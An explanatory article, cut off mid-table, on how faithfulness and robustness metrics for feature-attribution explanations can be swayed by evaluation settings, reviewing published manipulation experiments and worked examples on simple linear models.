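# How robustness, randomisation and faithfulness metrics for AI explanations can be manipulated

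## What explanation metrics measure and what can be changed to raise a score

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to show people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Much of it concerns neural networks, because nobody can tell why a network produced an output by reading its millions of learned weights. The most studied kind of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) an importance score for one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the picture, called an attribution map or saliency map.

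Explanation methods often contradict one another about the same prediction, so researchers evaluate them with metrics, which give each explanation a numerical score. People can often raise the score without improving the explanation, because calculating it involves a series of choices and there is rarely independent evidence of which choice was right.

### Feature attribution on a two-variable model

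Two explanations can disagree about which feature matters more and both be correct, even when the model is fully known. For example, the model f = 3a + b outputs 8 when a = 1 and b = 5. If we score each feature by slope, meaning how much the output rises when that feature rises by one, the scores are (3, 1) and a matters more. If we instead score each feature by how much it contributes to the output of 8, the scores are (3, 5) and b matters more.

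A neural network has no coefficients that a person could read in this way, and explanation methods differ in how they get scores from it. Several work backwards through the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods in detail.

- The gradient measures how fast the output changes under a tiny change in each feature; on the model above it gives (3, 1).
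- Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input; with a baseline of zero it gives (3, 5).
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer, under fixed rules, until it reaches the input.
- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but throws away negative signals on the way back through the network's ReLU units, the components that turn negative values into zero.
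- Grad-CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradient and sums them into a coarse map.

The other three need only the model's outputs.

- RISE hides random parts of an image many times over and averages the masks, giving each mask the weight of the model's score on what stayed visible.
- LIME fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour near one input and takes the scores from that.
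- KernelSHAP uses the outputs on partly blanked inputs to estimate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players.

### Why there is usually no correct explanation to compare with

With d features, there are d unknown scores but only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit, as Wang and colleagues point out. Researchers use axioms to rule some of them out. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the model's output, or to the difference between that output and the output at the baseline. Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for any feature that changes the prediction. Linearity requires the attribution for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of their attributions.

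On the two-variable model with a baseline of zero, completeness rules out (3, 1) but allows (4, 4) and (8, 0). Sensitivity rules out (8, 0), and linearity rules out (4, 4), leaving (3, 5). This result depends on taking zero to mean "absent". If the typical values in the data are a = 0 and b = 4 and these are used as the baseline, the baseline output is 4, the scores must sum to 8 − 4 = 4, and the same axioms lead to (3, 1). The axioms therefore settle the scores only once a baseline has been chosen, and that choice is still open to disagreement.

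Human judgement does not settle whether an explanation is correct either. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An attribution map that highlighted the snow would correctly show what the classifier used, but most people would think the map was wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications that proposed metrics, points out that a person who sees a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model failed.

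The most common way around this in their review, used in 119 publications, is to test on data with annotated or built-in answers. But these answers reflect what a person expects the model to use, and the model may have learned to use something else. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true labels. They add that because nobody can verify the explanation a metric scores, nobody can verify the score either. Researchers can still check whether a metric behaves consistently, but this doesn't show that it measures the right thing.

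Researchers list properties that a good explanation should have and build tests for them. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) distinguish a property, such as faithfulness, from the metric used to measure it, and note that the step from property to metric is neither unique nor exact. For example, Hedström and colleagues explained one digit classifier with three methods and scored the results with two faithfulness metrics. The gradient method ranked first under one metric and last under the other.

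### The six families of metrics

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2022) introduced a widely used software toolkit for grading explanations. The paper sorts metrics into six families and indicates whether a higher or lower score is better for each.

| Family | What it tests | An example | Good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the features with high scores are the ones the output depends on | Remove features in order of importance and record the output (Pixel Flipping) | High |
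| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays put when the input changes slightly and the output hardly changes | Largest change in the explanation over many noisy copies (Max-Sensitivity) | Low |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when random values replace the model's weights, or a random class replaces the target | Model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) | High |
| Localisation | Whether the scores fall inside a region marked as relevant | Check that the top-scoring pixel lies on the object (Pointing Game) | High |
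| Complexity | Whether a few features carry the explanation | Entropy of the scores | Low |
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation obeys a formal rule | Compare the sum of the scores with the change in output (Completeness) | High |

Lower robustness scores are better because the metrics measure fragility, so a Max-Sensitivity of zero means that the explanation never changed. Each family also has exceptions to its usual direction. Pixel Flipping is a faithfulness metric, but when an evaluator summarises it as the area under the output curve, a low score is better because the output should drop sharply early on. Sparseness is a complexity metric, but a high score is better. A randomisation test that reports the similarity of two maps, for instance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), has the opposite direction to one that reports their distance.

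Definitions of the metrics also vary. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) describes randomisation metrics as a check that explanations remain stable under small perturbations. The toolkit classifies that check as robustness. Under its randomisation metrics, an explanation fails if it stays stable when the model's weights are randomised.

No family of metrics is much use alone. For example, a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect robustness score but fail the randomisation test.

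### A metric as a function

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, write a metric in a general form that, in words, comes to

F(model, input, explanation, settings) = score.

The evaluator wants to grade the first three entries. The settings are everything the evaluator must choose before the computation can run: how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, how to scale the scores, and how to reduce a curve to one number.

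The two-variable model shows how one setting can change which explanation scores better. A crude deletion test replaces the feature that each explanation scores highest, and the explanation that makes the output fall further wins. If the replacement value is zero, the slope scores (3, 1) lead to the removal of a, and the output falls from 8 to 5. The contribution scores (3, 5) lead to the removal of b, and the output falls to 3, so contribution wins. If features are instead replaced with their typical values, a = 0 and b = 4, removing a still brings the output to 5, but removing b brings it only to 7, so slope wins. The model, the input and both explanations are the same in both tests. Each replacement rule is defensible, and under each the winner is the attribution that follows from the axioms with that same baseline.

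Some families of metric have more settings to change than others. Wickstrøm and colleagues count at least three settings for a faithfulness metric and one or none for a typical localisation metric, although someone must still draw the region. Some complexity metrics have no settings. For robustness, the Max-Sensitivity example in the Quantus documentation sets six things: the number of noisy copies, a bound on the noise, the type of noise, the measure of difference between two explanations, and two norms for scaling. In a large comparison, Quantus counts each configuration as a separate metric.

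Pixel Flipping can be computed from a finished explanation map. Max-Sensitivity has to recompute the explanation on noisy inputs, and the MPRT has to recompute it on altered models, so both need the explanation method and any parameters it has.

### Four things to change, and who can change them

The formula has four entries, and a change in any of them can move the score.

Whoever runs the evaluation chooses the settings. For a shared benchmark, that is the benchmark's builder. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, uses the same feature groupings and baselines in every metric as it used to compute the attributions. This leaves one choice instead of two, but on the two-variable model, at least, using the baseline as the replacement helps the attribution computed from that baseline. Very often, though, the evaluator is the method's own author. Dembinsky and colleagues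 found that new metrics usually appear in the same papers as new explanation methods, so one group may design the method, the test and its settings.

Method authors can tune an explanation method's parameters to raise its score on a metric. *EVO-LRP* (2025) does this openly, using an evolutionary search to adjust the parameters of LRP for better faithfulness, sparseness and sensitivity scores. This is legitimate, and the tuned explanations may well be better, but the same scores can no longer serve as independent evidence that they are. Dembinsky and colleagues raise this worry about explanation methods that build a metric into their own objective, and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Gipiškis and Kurasova use the term "gaming risk" for ways a method could score well without improving the property the metric is meant to measure.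 In their example of deletion, a method could pick pixels whose removal produces an unnatural image. The model's confidence then drops because the image is out of distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, even if the pixels did not matter to the original prediction.

A model's owner can change its explanations by retraining it. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes the basic manoeuvre as replacing the model f with a model f′ that makes nearly the same predictions but has different explanations. An owner facing an audit has an obvious reason to do this. Explanations also change with the learning rate, the optimiser and the split of the data, so two teams that honestly train "the same" model may still produce different explanations for the metric to evaluate.

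The input is the part that the most people can change. An outside attacker who can only submit an image may add a perturbation, too small to see, that changes the explanation but not the prediction. A benchmark builder chooses which images enter the test, and a method author chooses which ones to print in the paper.

### Who is misled, and whether anyone meant it

The attacks that Baniecki and Biecek survey mislead the person who receives the explanation, such as an auditor or a judge weighing a bail decision. The attacker alters the data or the model to give that person a false idea of how the model works. An attack on the evaluation instead misleads readers of a comparison about which explanation method is best. Wickstrøm and colleagues framed one version as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker leaves the model, the input and the explanations unchanged and searches for favourable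 evaluation settings. They demonstrated it only for faithfulness metrics. A single change, such as retraining the model, can mislead an auditor and also raise a faithfulness score. It may also mislead the auditor without changing any score, so a good score doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the explanation.

Intent is harder to see than the target. Imagine three papers with identical tables, each reporting the two-variable comparison with zero as the replacement and concluding that contribution beats slope. For the first paper, the author tried both replacement rules and kept the one that favoured the preferred method, which is deliberate manipulation. For the second, the author ran both in good faith, found the results with typical values confusing, and left them out to keep the story simple, which is selective reporting. For the third, the author copied the zero from an earlier paper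 and never tried anything else.

The third case is probably the most common. Wickstrøm and colleagues observe that researchers tend to choose settings by their own judgement, often from earlier studies, and commonly use a single replacement rule because running many takes a lot of computation. Seth and Sankarapu therefore discuss intentional and unintentional manipulation together. When a reader is deciding whether to believe a ranking, the author's motive matters less than whether the ranking would hold under settings the paper does not report. A table of scores is not evidence that the author manipulated the ranking deliberately.

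## Choosing evaluation settings so that a preferred method wins

To compute most faithfulness metrics, the evaluator removes the features that an explanation scores highest and records how the model's output changes. In the two-variable model, the value substituted for the removed features can by itself change which method wins, and the full test involves several more choices.

### The deletion curve

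Suppose a network has classified a photo as a dog, and an evaluator wants to grade an attribution map for that prediction. A typical test has five steps.

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Split the ranking into groups of equal size.
3. Replace the pixels in the top group with something meant to be uninformative, such as black or random noise, and record the network's output for "dog".
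4. Replace the next group as well, record the output again, and continue until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the outputs against the number of groups replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

A deletion curve plots the model's output as the evaluator replaces pixels, starting with those the explanation map scores highest. If the output depends on those pixels, it falls early and the area under the curve is small, so a small area is good. Pixel Flipping is a version of this test. For an insertion curve, the evaluator starts with every pixel replaced and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

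The model f = 3a + b outputs 5 when a = 1 and b = 2, and its two features can be removed in only two orders. The area here is the sum of the outputs after each removal.

| Replacement values (a, b) | Order of removal | Output after one removal | Output after both | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a, then b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | b, then a | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0.8, 0) | a, then b | 4.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
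| (0.8, 0) | b, then a | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

If the features are replaced with zeros, an explanation that ranks a first wins. If a is replaced with 0.8 instead, an explanation that ranks b first wins, because changing a from 1 to 0.8 hardly affects the output. Both choices are reasonable, since zero is a common default and 0.8 could be the average value of a in the data. The slope scores (3, 1) and the contribution scores (3, 2) both rank a first, so both lose if the evaluator picks 0.8.

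In any linear model, replacing a feature of weight w and value x with r lowers the output by w(x − r). The output stays lower by that amount at every later step, so removing the features with the largest losses first gives the smallest area under the output curve. When r is zero, this means removing features in descending order of w times x. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that four methods produce this order on a linear model: Integrated Gradients, RISE, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Occlusion, which blanks one feature at a time and records the drop. An evaluator who replaces features with zero therefore guarantees these methods the best score on such a model.

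Picard and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient is optimal when the evaluator adds uniform noise to the removed features, but their proof appears to have a sign error. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to a feature raises the output by half that feature's weight on average, so removing the features with the largest weights first gives the largest area, which is the worst score. The error doesn't affect their broader point, because the table above relies only on two fixed replacements.

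### What the evaluator has to choose

Wickstrøm and colleagues name four settings that an evaluator must choose for a faithfulness metric: the group size, the perturbation function (the rule for replacing pixels), the aggregation and the normalisation.

Smaller groups require more runs of the model. An image of 28 × 28 pixels needs 56 runs with groups of 14 pixels, but only 14 with groups of 56. Very small groups also risk adversarial effects, in which changing a few pixels flips the prediction for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. Large groups give a coarse curve and can hide real differences between explanations. On the two-variable model, for example, a group size of two removes both features at once, so every explanation gets the same score.

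The perturbation function is harder to choose because no replacement is neutral for every model. Zero may be reasonable for photographs, but it leaves a black background unchanged. Filling the gap with a generative model looks more natural, but it can restore the evidence that the evaluator removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of the classifier that recognised huskies by the snow behind them. If the evaluator removes the snow, the generative model paints in more snow. They also fed a network images made entirely of common replacements, and it confidently predicted a class for most of them.

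Aggregation turns the curve into one number. If that number is the area under the curve, it depends only on the order in which an explanation ranks the features. The main alternative is to correlate the outputs with the total attribution in each group, which also takes the size of the scores into account. Two explanations with the same ranking can therefore get different correlations even though their areas are equal.

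Normalisation puts the attribution scores of different methods on a common scale. This can affect metrics that depend on the size of the scores. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change the area under a deletion curve, because the features are still removed in the same order.

The evaluator can also remove the least important features first, or stop once the prediction changes instead of replacing the whole image. The Quantus documentation for Pixel Flipping describes an option to take the absolute value of the scores, which moves strong evidence against the class to the top of the ranking. Another option sets whether the metric records the network's raw score for the class or its probability. The probability can fall because another class's raw score rose, even if the class's own raw score did not change.

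Using the default settings does not avoid the problem. For this metric, the toolkit by default replaces one pixel at a time with black, with normalisation on, absolute values off, and probabilities as the output. On images of white digits against a black background, much of the test then consists of replacing black pixels with black ones.

*VARSHAP (2025)* introduces an attribution method and tests it with a correlation-based faithfulness metric, using 100 runs, subsets of six features, and black or uniform replacements. For another faithfulness metric, it removes one feature at a time. Reporting these settings is good practice, but readers can't tell from them alone whether subsets of ten would have produced the same ranking. For this kind of check, Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* uses a small image classifier to show how to measure the effect of the replacement value,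 patch size and number of runs.

### Searching for a favourable setting

Wickstrøm and colleagues turn this freedom into an attack. The attacker lists settings that reviewers would accept because published papers already use them. This list is called the feasible set. The attacker then searches it for the setting that gives the most useful result and reports only that one. If the list is short, the attacker can try every setting.

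They define two versions. Intra-manipulation improves the score of a single explanation. If H is the feasible set and h is one setting in it, the attacker solves

maximise F(model, input, explanation, h) over all h in H.

Inter-manipulation targets a comparison. Every method gets the same setting, and the attacker picks the setting that most favours one of them, called the focus method:

maximise F(focus method, h) − the sum of F(each rival, h) over all h in H.

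Both formulas assume that a high score is good. The experiments use the deletion area, for which a low score is good, so the attacker has to minimise instead. Even then, the formula for inter-manipulation does not match all the published results. With two rivals, it rewards settings that enlarge all three areas, because it subtracts the sum of the rivals' areas from the focus method's single area. But the setting reported as most favourable to KernelSHAP on handwritten digits roughly halves all three. The results fit a slightly different rule, in which the attacker minimises the focus method's area minus the average area of its rivals.

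The experiments compare LRP, KernelSHAP and Saliency, which is another name for the plain gradient method. They cover four image datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Network | Images tested | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | LeNet | 1,000 | 14, 28, 56 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | LeNet | 1,000 | 14, 28, 56 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | LeNet | 500 | 14, 28, 56 |
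| ImageNet | Photographs | ResNet18 | 100 | 112, 224, 448 |

For each dataset the attacker could also choose Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blurring as the replacement, and could switch normalisation on or off. With three group sizes, that makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 settings. If the normalisation only rescaled the scores, it had no effect on the area, and there were only nine different tests. Every comparison started from the middle group size with uniform noise and no normalisation.

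Changing one setting was enough to reverse a ranking on MNIST. Wickstrøm and colleagues kept everything else the same and replaced uniform noise with blurring:

| Method | Area with uniform noise | Area with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Lower scores are better, so LRP moved from last place to first, replacing Saliency. A paper could report either column without raising suspicion.

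The linear case suggests why blurring helped LRP, which Wickstrøm and colleagues do not explain. Blurring leaves most of the black background black, so ranking background pixels highly does not improve an explanation's result. Uniform noise brightens the background, and those pixels can then affect the output. Basic LRP gives a zero-valued pixel a score of zero, while the gradient can give it a high score. It would make sense for LRP to do better with blurring and the gradient to do better with uniform noise. Nobody appears to have tested this on these networks.

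### Where the search changed the winner

The full inter-manipulation experiment had mixed results. This table shows which method ranked first under the starting settings and after the attacker tried to favour each method in turn.

| Dataset | Starting settings | Favouring LRP | Favouring Saliency | Favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
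| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

The favoured method already ranked first in four of the twelve attempts. In three of the other eight, the attack put a different method first.

PneumoniaMNIST is the most worrying case because any of the three methods can win, though two of the wins are narrow. When the attacker favoured Saliency, it beat KernelSHAP with a score of 19.61 against 19.99. When the attacker favoured KernelSHAP, it beat Saliency with 19.55 against 19.95. The tables give no error bars, and some of the replacements are random, so another run might reverse either result. This uncertainty weakens the experiment, but it also helps an attacker, who can report scores to two decimal places without error bars and present a difference of 0.4 as a win.

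The change on MNIST is much larger. With the settings that favoured LRP, the areas were 37.79 for LRP, 46.23 for Saliency and 50.77 for KernelSHAP. LRP's area rose from 25.19, which looks worse, but readers of a published comparison would see only the new numbers, in which LRP has the lowest area.

An attack can also help a method that still loses. On ImageNet, KernelSHAP was initially 3.79 behind Saliency, a gap of about 3%. After the attacker chose settings to favour KernelSHAP, the gap shrank to 0.45, or 0.6%, so an author could describe the two methods as about equally faithful.

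A winning setting may still have existed in the cases where the search failed. On FashionMNIST, the settings chosen to favour LRP gave it an area of 35.42, just behind Saliency's 34.75 and well ahead of KernelSHAP's 41.42. A rule that compares the focus method with the average of its rivals can produce this kind of result, because a large win over one rival makes up for a narrow loss to the other. An attacker who wanted only first place would compare the focus method with its best rival instead, and might find a setting that this search missed.

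The ImageNet results are also puzzling, because Saliency came first under every ImageNet setting in the table above but has the worst average rank over the feasible set. Wickstrøm and colleagues report each method's average rank separately, as part of a proposed defence called mean resilience rank. Saliency may lose under many of the settings that the inter-manipulation tables leave out, but then the search should have found at least one of them. Wickstrøm and colleagues may instead have ranked the methods image by image. Saliency could then lose narrowly on most images but win by enough on a few to have the lowest average area. Until someone resolves this, the ImageNet result is weak evidence that Saliency's lead is safe.

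### How much of the single-method gain is a change of scale

Intra-manipulation produced the largest changes in score. Across the twelve combinations of method and dataset, the area fell by 66% to 82%. On PneumoniaMNIST, for example, the area for Saliency fell from 23.28 to 4.23.

Wickstrøm and colleagues describe improvements of up to 130%, but it is unclear how they calculated this figure. The largest fall is 82% of the starting score, while even the smallest difference is almost 200% of the manipulated score. Dividing the difference by the average of the two scores gives a maximum of 138%, which is closer but still doesn't match.

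A more serious problem is that much of the gain may come from the way the area is calculated. On the poster that Wickstrøm and colleagues presented with the paper, the model's output runs from 0 to 1, so its average could not exceed 1. But the published areas for the smaller images are mostly between 4 and 50, which suggests that the researchers added up the area over all the removal steps without dividing by the number of steps. If so, a test with fewer steps gives a smaller area even when the curve has the same shape.

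Dividing 784 pixels into groups of 28 gives 28 recorded outputs with 27 gaps between them. If each gap has a width of one, the largest possible area is 27. Groups of 56 leave 13 gaps, and groups of 14 leave 55. Changing only the group size should therefore multiply every area by about 13/27 (0.481) for groups of 56 and 55/27 (2.04) for groups of 14. On MNIST, the settings chosen to favour KernelSHAP multiplied the areas of LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP by 0.479, 0.480 and 0.482. The settings chosen to favour Saliency multiplied them by 2.04, 2.05 and 2.06. In both cases, the attacker seems to have chosen settings equivalent to the original test with a different number of steps.

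KernelSHAP's gain on MNIST is therefore only apparent. Its gap behind Saliency shrank from 3.71 to 1.81, but its area was about 18% larger than Saliency's both before and after.

The same correction reduces the gains from intra-manipulation. Picking the largest groups roughly halves the area without improving the explanation, so an attacker who wants the smallest area has a strong incentive to pick them. LRP's area on MNIST fell by 69%, from 25.20 to 7.86. If the search always picked the largest groups, dividing by the number of gaps turns these areas into average outputs of 0.93 and 0.60, a fall of only 35%. Under the same assumption, the corrected falls for all twelve combinations range from about 30% to 62%. These are still large changes, but the original figures would lead a reader to think the explanation had improved far more than it had.

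The calculation is an inference from the published tables and could be checked against the released code. The tables contain at least one inconsistency. KernelSHAP's starting area on FashionMNIST is 18.28 in the intra-manipulation results but 21.45 in the inter-manipulation results, although the starting settings are supposed to be the same.

The scale problem does not affect the changes in which method ranks first. Every method in a comparison has the same group size and therefore the same scale, so dividing by the number of steps leaves the order unchanged. Wickstrøm and colleagues warn against comparing intra-manipulated scores between methods, because each score may come from a different setting. Because of the scale problem, even two scores for the same method are comparable only if the number of steps is the same or the area has been averaged over the steps.

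### More methods and more replacements

The experiment was small, with three explanation methods and nine or eighteen settings. Wickstrøm's *The Price of Freedom* presented the attack again at a 2024 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, but the proposed extension to robustness and randomisation metrics does not seem to have appeared. More recent work has instead added evidence about faithfulness.

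Picard and colleagues tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network with more than 2,000 ImageNet images, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels. Some replacements added noise, some used a single value such as zero or the mean, some shuffled or averaged nearby pixels, and some kept part of the image's frequency content. The deletion ranking of the methods changed sharply from one replacement to another, and they found the same instability on a vision transformer, which has a very different design. They were not looking for settings that favoured a particular method. An attacker with this many methods and replacements to choose from would have much more room to manipulate the ranking than in the original attack.

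Insertion rankings changed less, but a stable ranking is not necessarily a good measure of faithfulness. The insertion test starts from an image with every pixel replaced, and Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. They argue that insertion gives high scores to explanations that quickly bring the network back to familiar inputs, whichever replacement the evaluator uses.

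Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed Symmetric Relevance Gain, which subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, and found that it ranked six methods more consistently. Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 methods and 10 replacements and found that the rankings still depended on the replacement. They think the earlier test looked more reassuring because it left out replacements that remove a lot of information.

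Some recent papers use more than one replacement for removed pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness (2026)* computes the difference between insertion and deletion areas on 1,000 images with two perturbation functions, and measures how the choice of function changes the scores. *Learn to Rank (2026)* averages its metrics over black, mean and blurred replacements.

Averaging makes it harder to win by picking one convenient replacement, but the evaluator still chooses which replacements to average. In the MNIST results, averaging the areas for uniform noise and blurring puts Saliency first, with 21.6 against 22.3 for LRP. If an evaluator added a second, slightly stronger blur that happened to give the same scores as the first, LRP would win by 21.3 to 22.1. The result would have moved towards the method that blurring favours, even though the evaluator had tested more replacements and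 reported all of them.

### Choosing what faithfulness means

An evaluator can also choose a different faithfulness metric altogether, since the established ones can disagree.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three of them.

- Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after the evaluator removes the features that the explanation selected. A large drop is good.
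- Sufficiency is the drop after the evaluator keeps only those features and removes everything else. A small drop is good.
- Infidelity uses the attribution scores to predict how the output will change under many small or large changes to the input, and averages the squared error. A low value is good.

They prove that any two of these criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A made-up classifier of film reviews shows how this happens for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It gives a review 0.6 points if it contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and another 0.3 if it contains "funny", so a review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation of that score selects "superb" and another selects "funny".

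Removing "superb" doesn't change the score, because "brilliant" is still there, while removing "funny" lowers it by 0.3. The explanation that selected "funny" therefore wins on comprehensiveness. But keeping only "superb" leaves a score of 0.6, while keeping only "funny" leaves 0.3, so the explanation that selected "superb" wins on sufficiency. Both results are correct, because "superb" is sufficient for most of the score but not necessary for it.

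Infidelity can disagree with comprehensiveness even on f = 3a + b. At a = 1 and b = 5, the slope scores (3, 1) predict every change in the output exactly, so they have zero infidelity and beat the contribution scores (3, 5). The contribution scores win on single-feature comprehensiveness, which is the same as the earlier crude deletion test, when the deleted feature is replaced with zero. An author can therefore support either explanation with an established criterion.

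An evaluator can also choose a metric that the preferred method passes by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)*, a taxonomy of these methods, notes that evaluators sometimes use the completeness axiom, which fixes what the scores must sum to, as a faithfulness metric. Integrated Gradients would do well on this test, apart from numerical error, and the plain gradient usually would not. An evaluator could predict both results from the methods' definitions without collecting any data.

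An evaluator may have good reasons for choosing one criterion over another even when the criteria disagree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some questions open, and that the evaluator should answer them according to the explanation's purpose. They write each criterion in terms of three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Readers can then ask the evaluator to justify each choice separately.

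Shanklin and colleagues' case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses someone credit, listing the principal reasons for the decision. They examine a bank's proposed procedure for picking these reasons. It ranks possible lists of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons on each list, calculated with a version of Shapley values. They find that the form and purpose of the notice justify some of the choices behind this procedure but leave others unresolved.

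Requiring a lender to justify a setting by the purpose of the notice limits manipulation, because the lender can't defend the setting just by citing another paper that used it. But where the purpose doesn't determine which procedure to use, the lender can still try several acceptable ones and keep the one that produces the most convenient list of reasons.

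## How noise settings change robustness scores

Robustness tests add a little noise to the input and measure how much the explanation changes. Unlike faithfulness tests, they don't remove any features. If invisible changes to a photo rearrange its attribution map while the prediction stays the same, people have little reason to rely on the map. The evaluator chooses how much noise to add, how often to add it and how to measure the change in the explanation, and each choice can affect the score.

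### The formulas

Let φ(x) be the explanation of an input x, and let x′ be a noisy copy of x. The length of a list of numbers, written ‖·‖, is usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues proposed two metrics in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019):

Max-Sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Avg-Sensitivity = the mean of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over random x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

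The radius r limits the size of the noise. No program can try every x′ within the radius, so in practice Max-Sensitivity is the largest value among a limited number of randomly drawn x′.

The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, divides the movement of the explanation by the movement of the input:

Local Lipschitz estimate = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

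Agarwal and colleagues added the relative stability measures in 2022. These use percentage changes, and only count noisy copies that the model assigns to the same class as the original:

Relative input stability = the largest ‖(φ(x′) − φ(x)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖(x′ − x) / x‖

The divisions inside the bars are done feature by feature, and a small minimum value keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Relative representation stability replaces the input in the denominator with the activations of a hidden layer. Relative output stability replaces the whole denominator with the plain change in the model's raw class scores. Lower scores are better for all of these metrics.

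A robustness metric can rate one correct explanation above another. For the model f = 3a + b, the slope scores are (3, 1) for every input, so they get zero on every metric. The contribution scores, with a baseline of zero, are (3a, b). They look less robust only because the contributions themselves change with the input. If a and b can each change by 0.02, the contribution scores have a Max-Sensitivity of about 0.063, the length of (0.06, 0.02). Their local Lipschitz estimate is 3, and their relative input stability is 1.

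### What a radius of 0.02 means

Papers often describe the noise with a single number, but that number can mean several different things. For a model that adds up the brightness of all 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, the correct contribution explanation scores each pixel by its brightness. This explanation is identical to the image, so noise changes the explanation by exactly as much as it changes the image.

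If r = 0.02 limits each pixel separately, then in the worst case all 784 pixels move by 0.02, and the explanation moves by √784 × 0.02 = 28 × 0.02 = 0.56.

Uniform random noise between −0.02 and 0.02 hardly ever comes close to this. Its typical size is 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115 per pixel, so the explanation moves by about 28 × 0.0115 = 0.32. The result varies by only about 0.005 between draws, because the large and small changes average out over 784 pixels. Even a million draws would probably not reach 0.36.

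If r instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the explanation can move by at most 0.02.

| Meaning of 0.02 | Movement of the explanation |
|---|---|
| Limit for each pixel, true maximum | 0.56 |
| Limit for each pixel, typical uniform draw | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of Gaussian noise, typical draw | 0.56 |
| Limit for the length of the whole change, true maximum | 0.02 |

A paper could therefore report 0.56 or 0.02 for the same explanation and the same stated radius. The gap grows with the size of the image. A colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a limit of 0.02 for each value allows the image to move a Euclidean distance of about 7.8.

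The local Lipschitz estimate avoids this problem in the example because the explanation and the input always move by the same distance, so the ratio is 1. The estimate still depends on units. If the evaluator multiplies every attribution score by ten, the estimate is ten times larger.

### Settings in recent papers

Other settings matter too. This table lists the main ones and the choice that usually gives a lower, and so better, Max-Sensitivity.

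| Setting | Options | What usually lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | Any positive number | A small radius |
| Norm for the radius | Each feature separately, or the length of the whole change | The length of the whole change |
| Noise distribution | Uniform, Gaussian | Uniform, for the same stated number |
| Noisy copies | Often 10 to 200 | Few copies |
| Normalisation | None, by the size of the explanation, or by the size of the input | Depends on the units |
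| Copies that change the prediction | Keep or drop | Drop |

Evaluators have a good reason to drop noisy copies that change the model's prediction: an explanation of the top class should change when that class switches from "dog" to "cat". But dropping them also removes the cases closest to a decision boundary, where explanations may be least stable. If the evaluator drops the whole image whenever one copy changes class, the final average covers only the easier images.

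Standard tools normalise Max-Sensitivity differently. Captum, a widely used library for explaining PyTorch models, divides the change in the explanation by the size of the original explanation, while the Quantus toolkit divides it by the size of the input. Two papers can therefore both report "Max-Sensitivity" scores that are not directly comparable.

Recent papers also use different amounts of noise. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) audited explanations of malnutrition predictions in Madagascar with its own robustness measure.

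| Paper | Metric | Noisy copies | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VARSHAP* | Local Lipschitz estimate | 10 | Standard deviation 0.2 |
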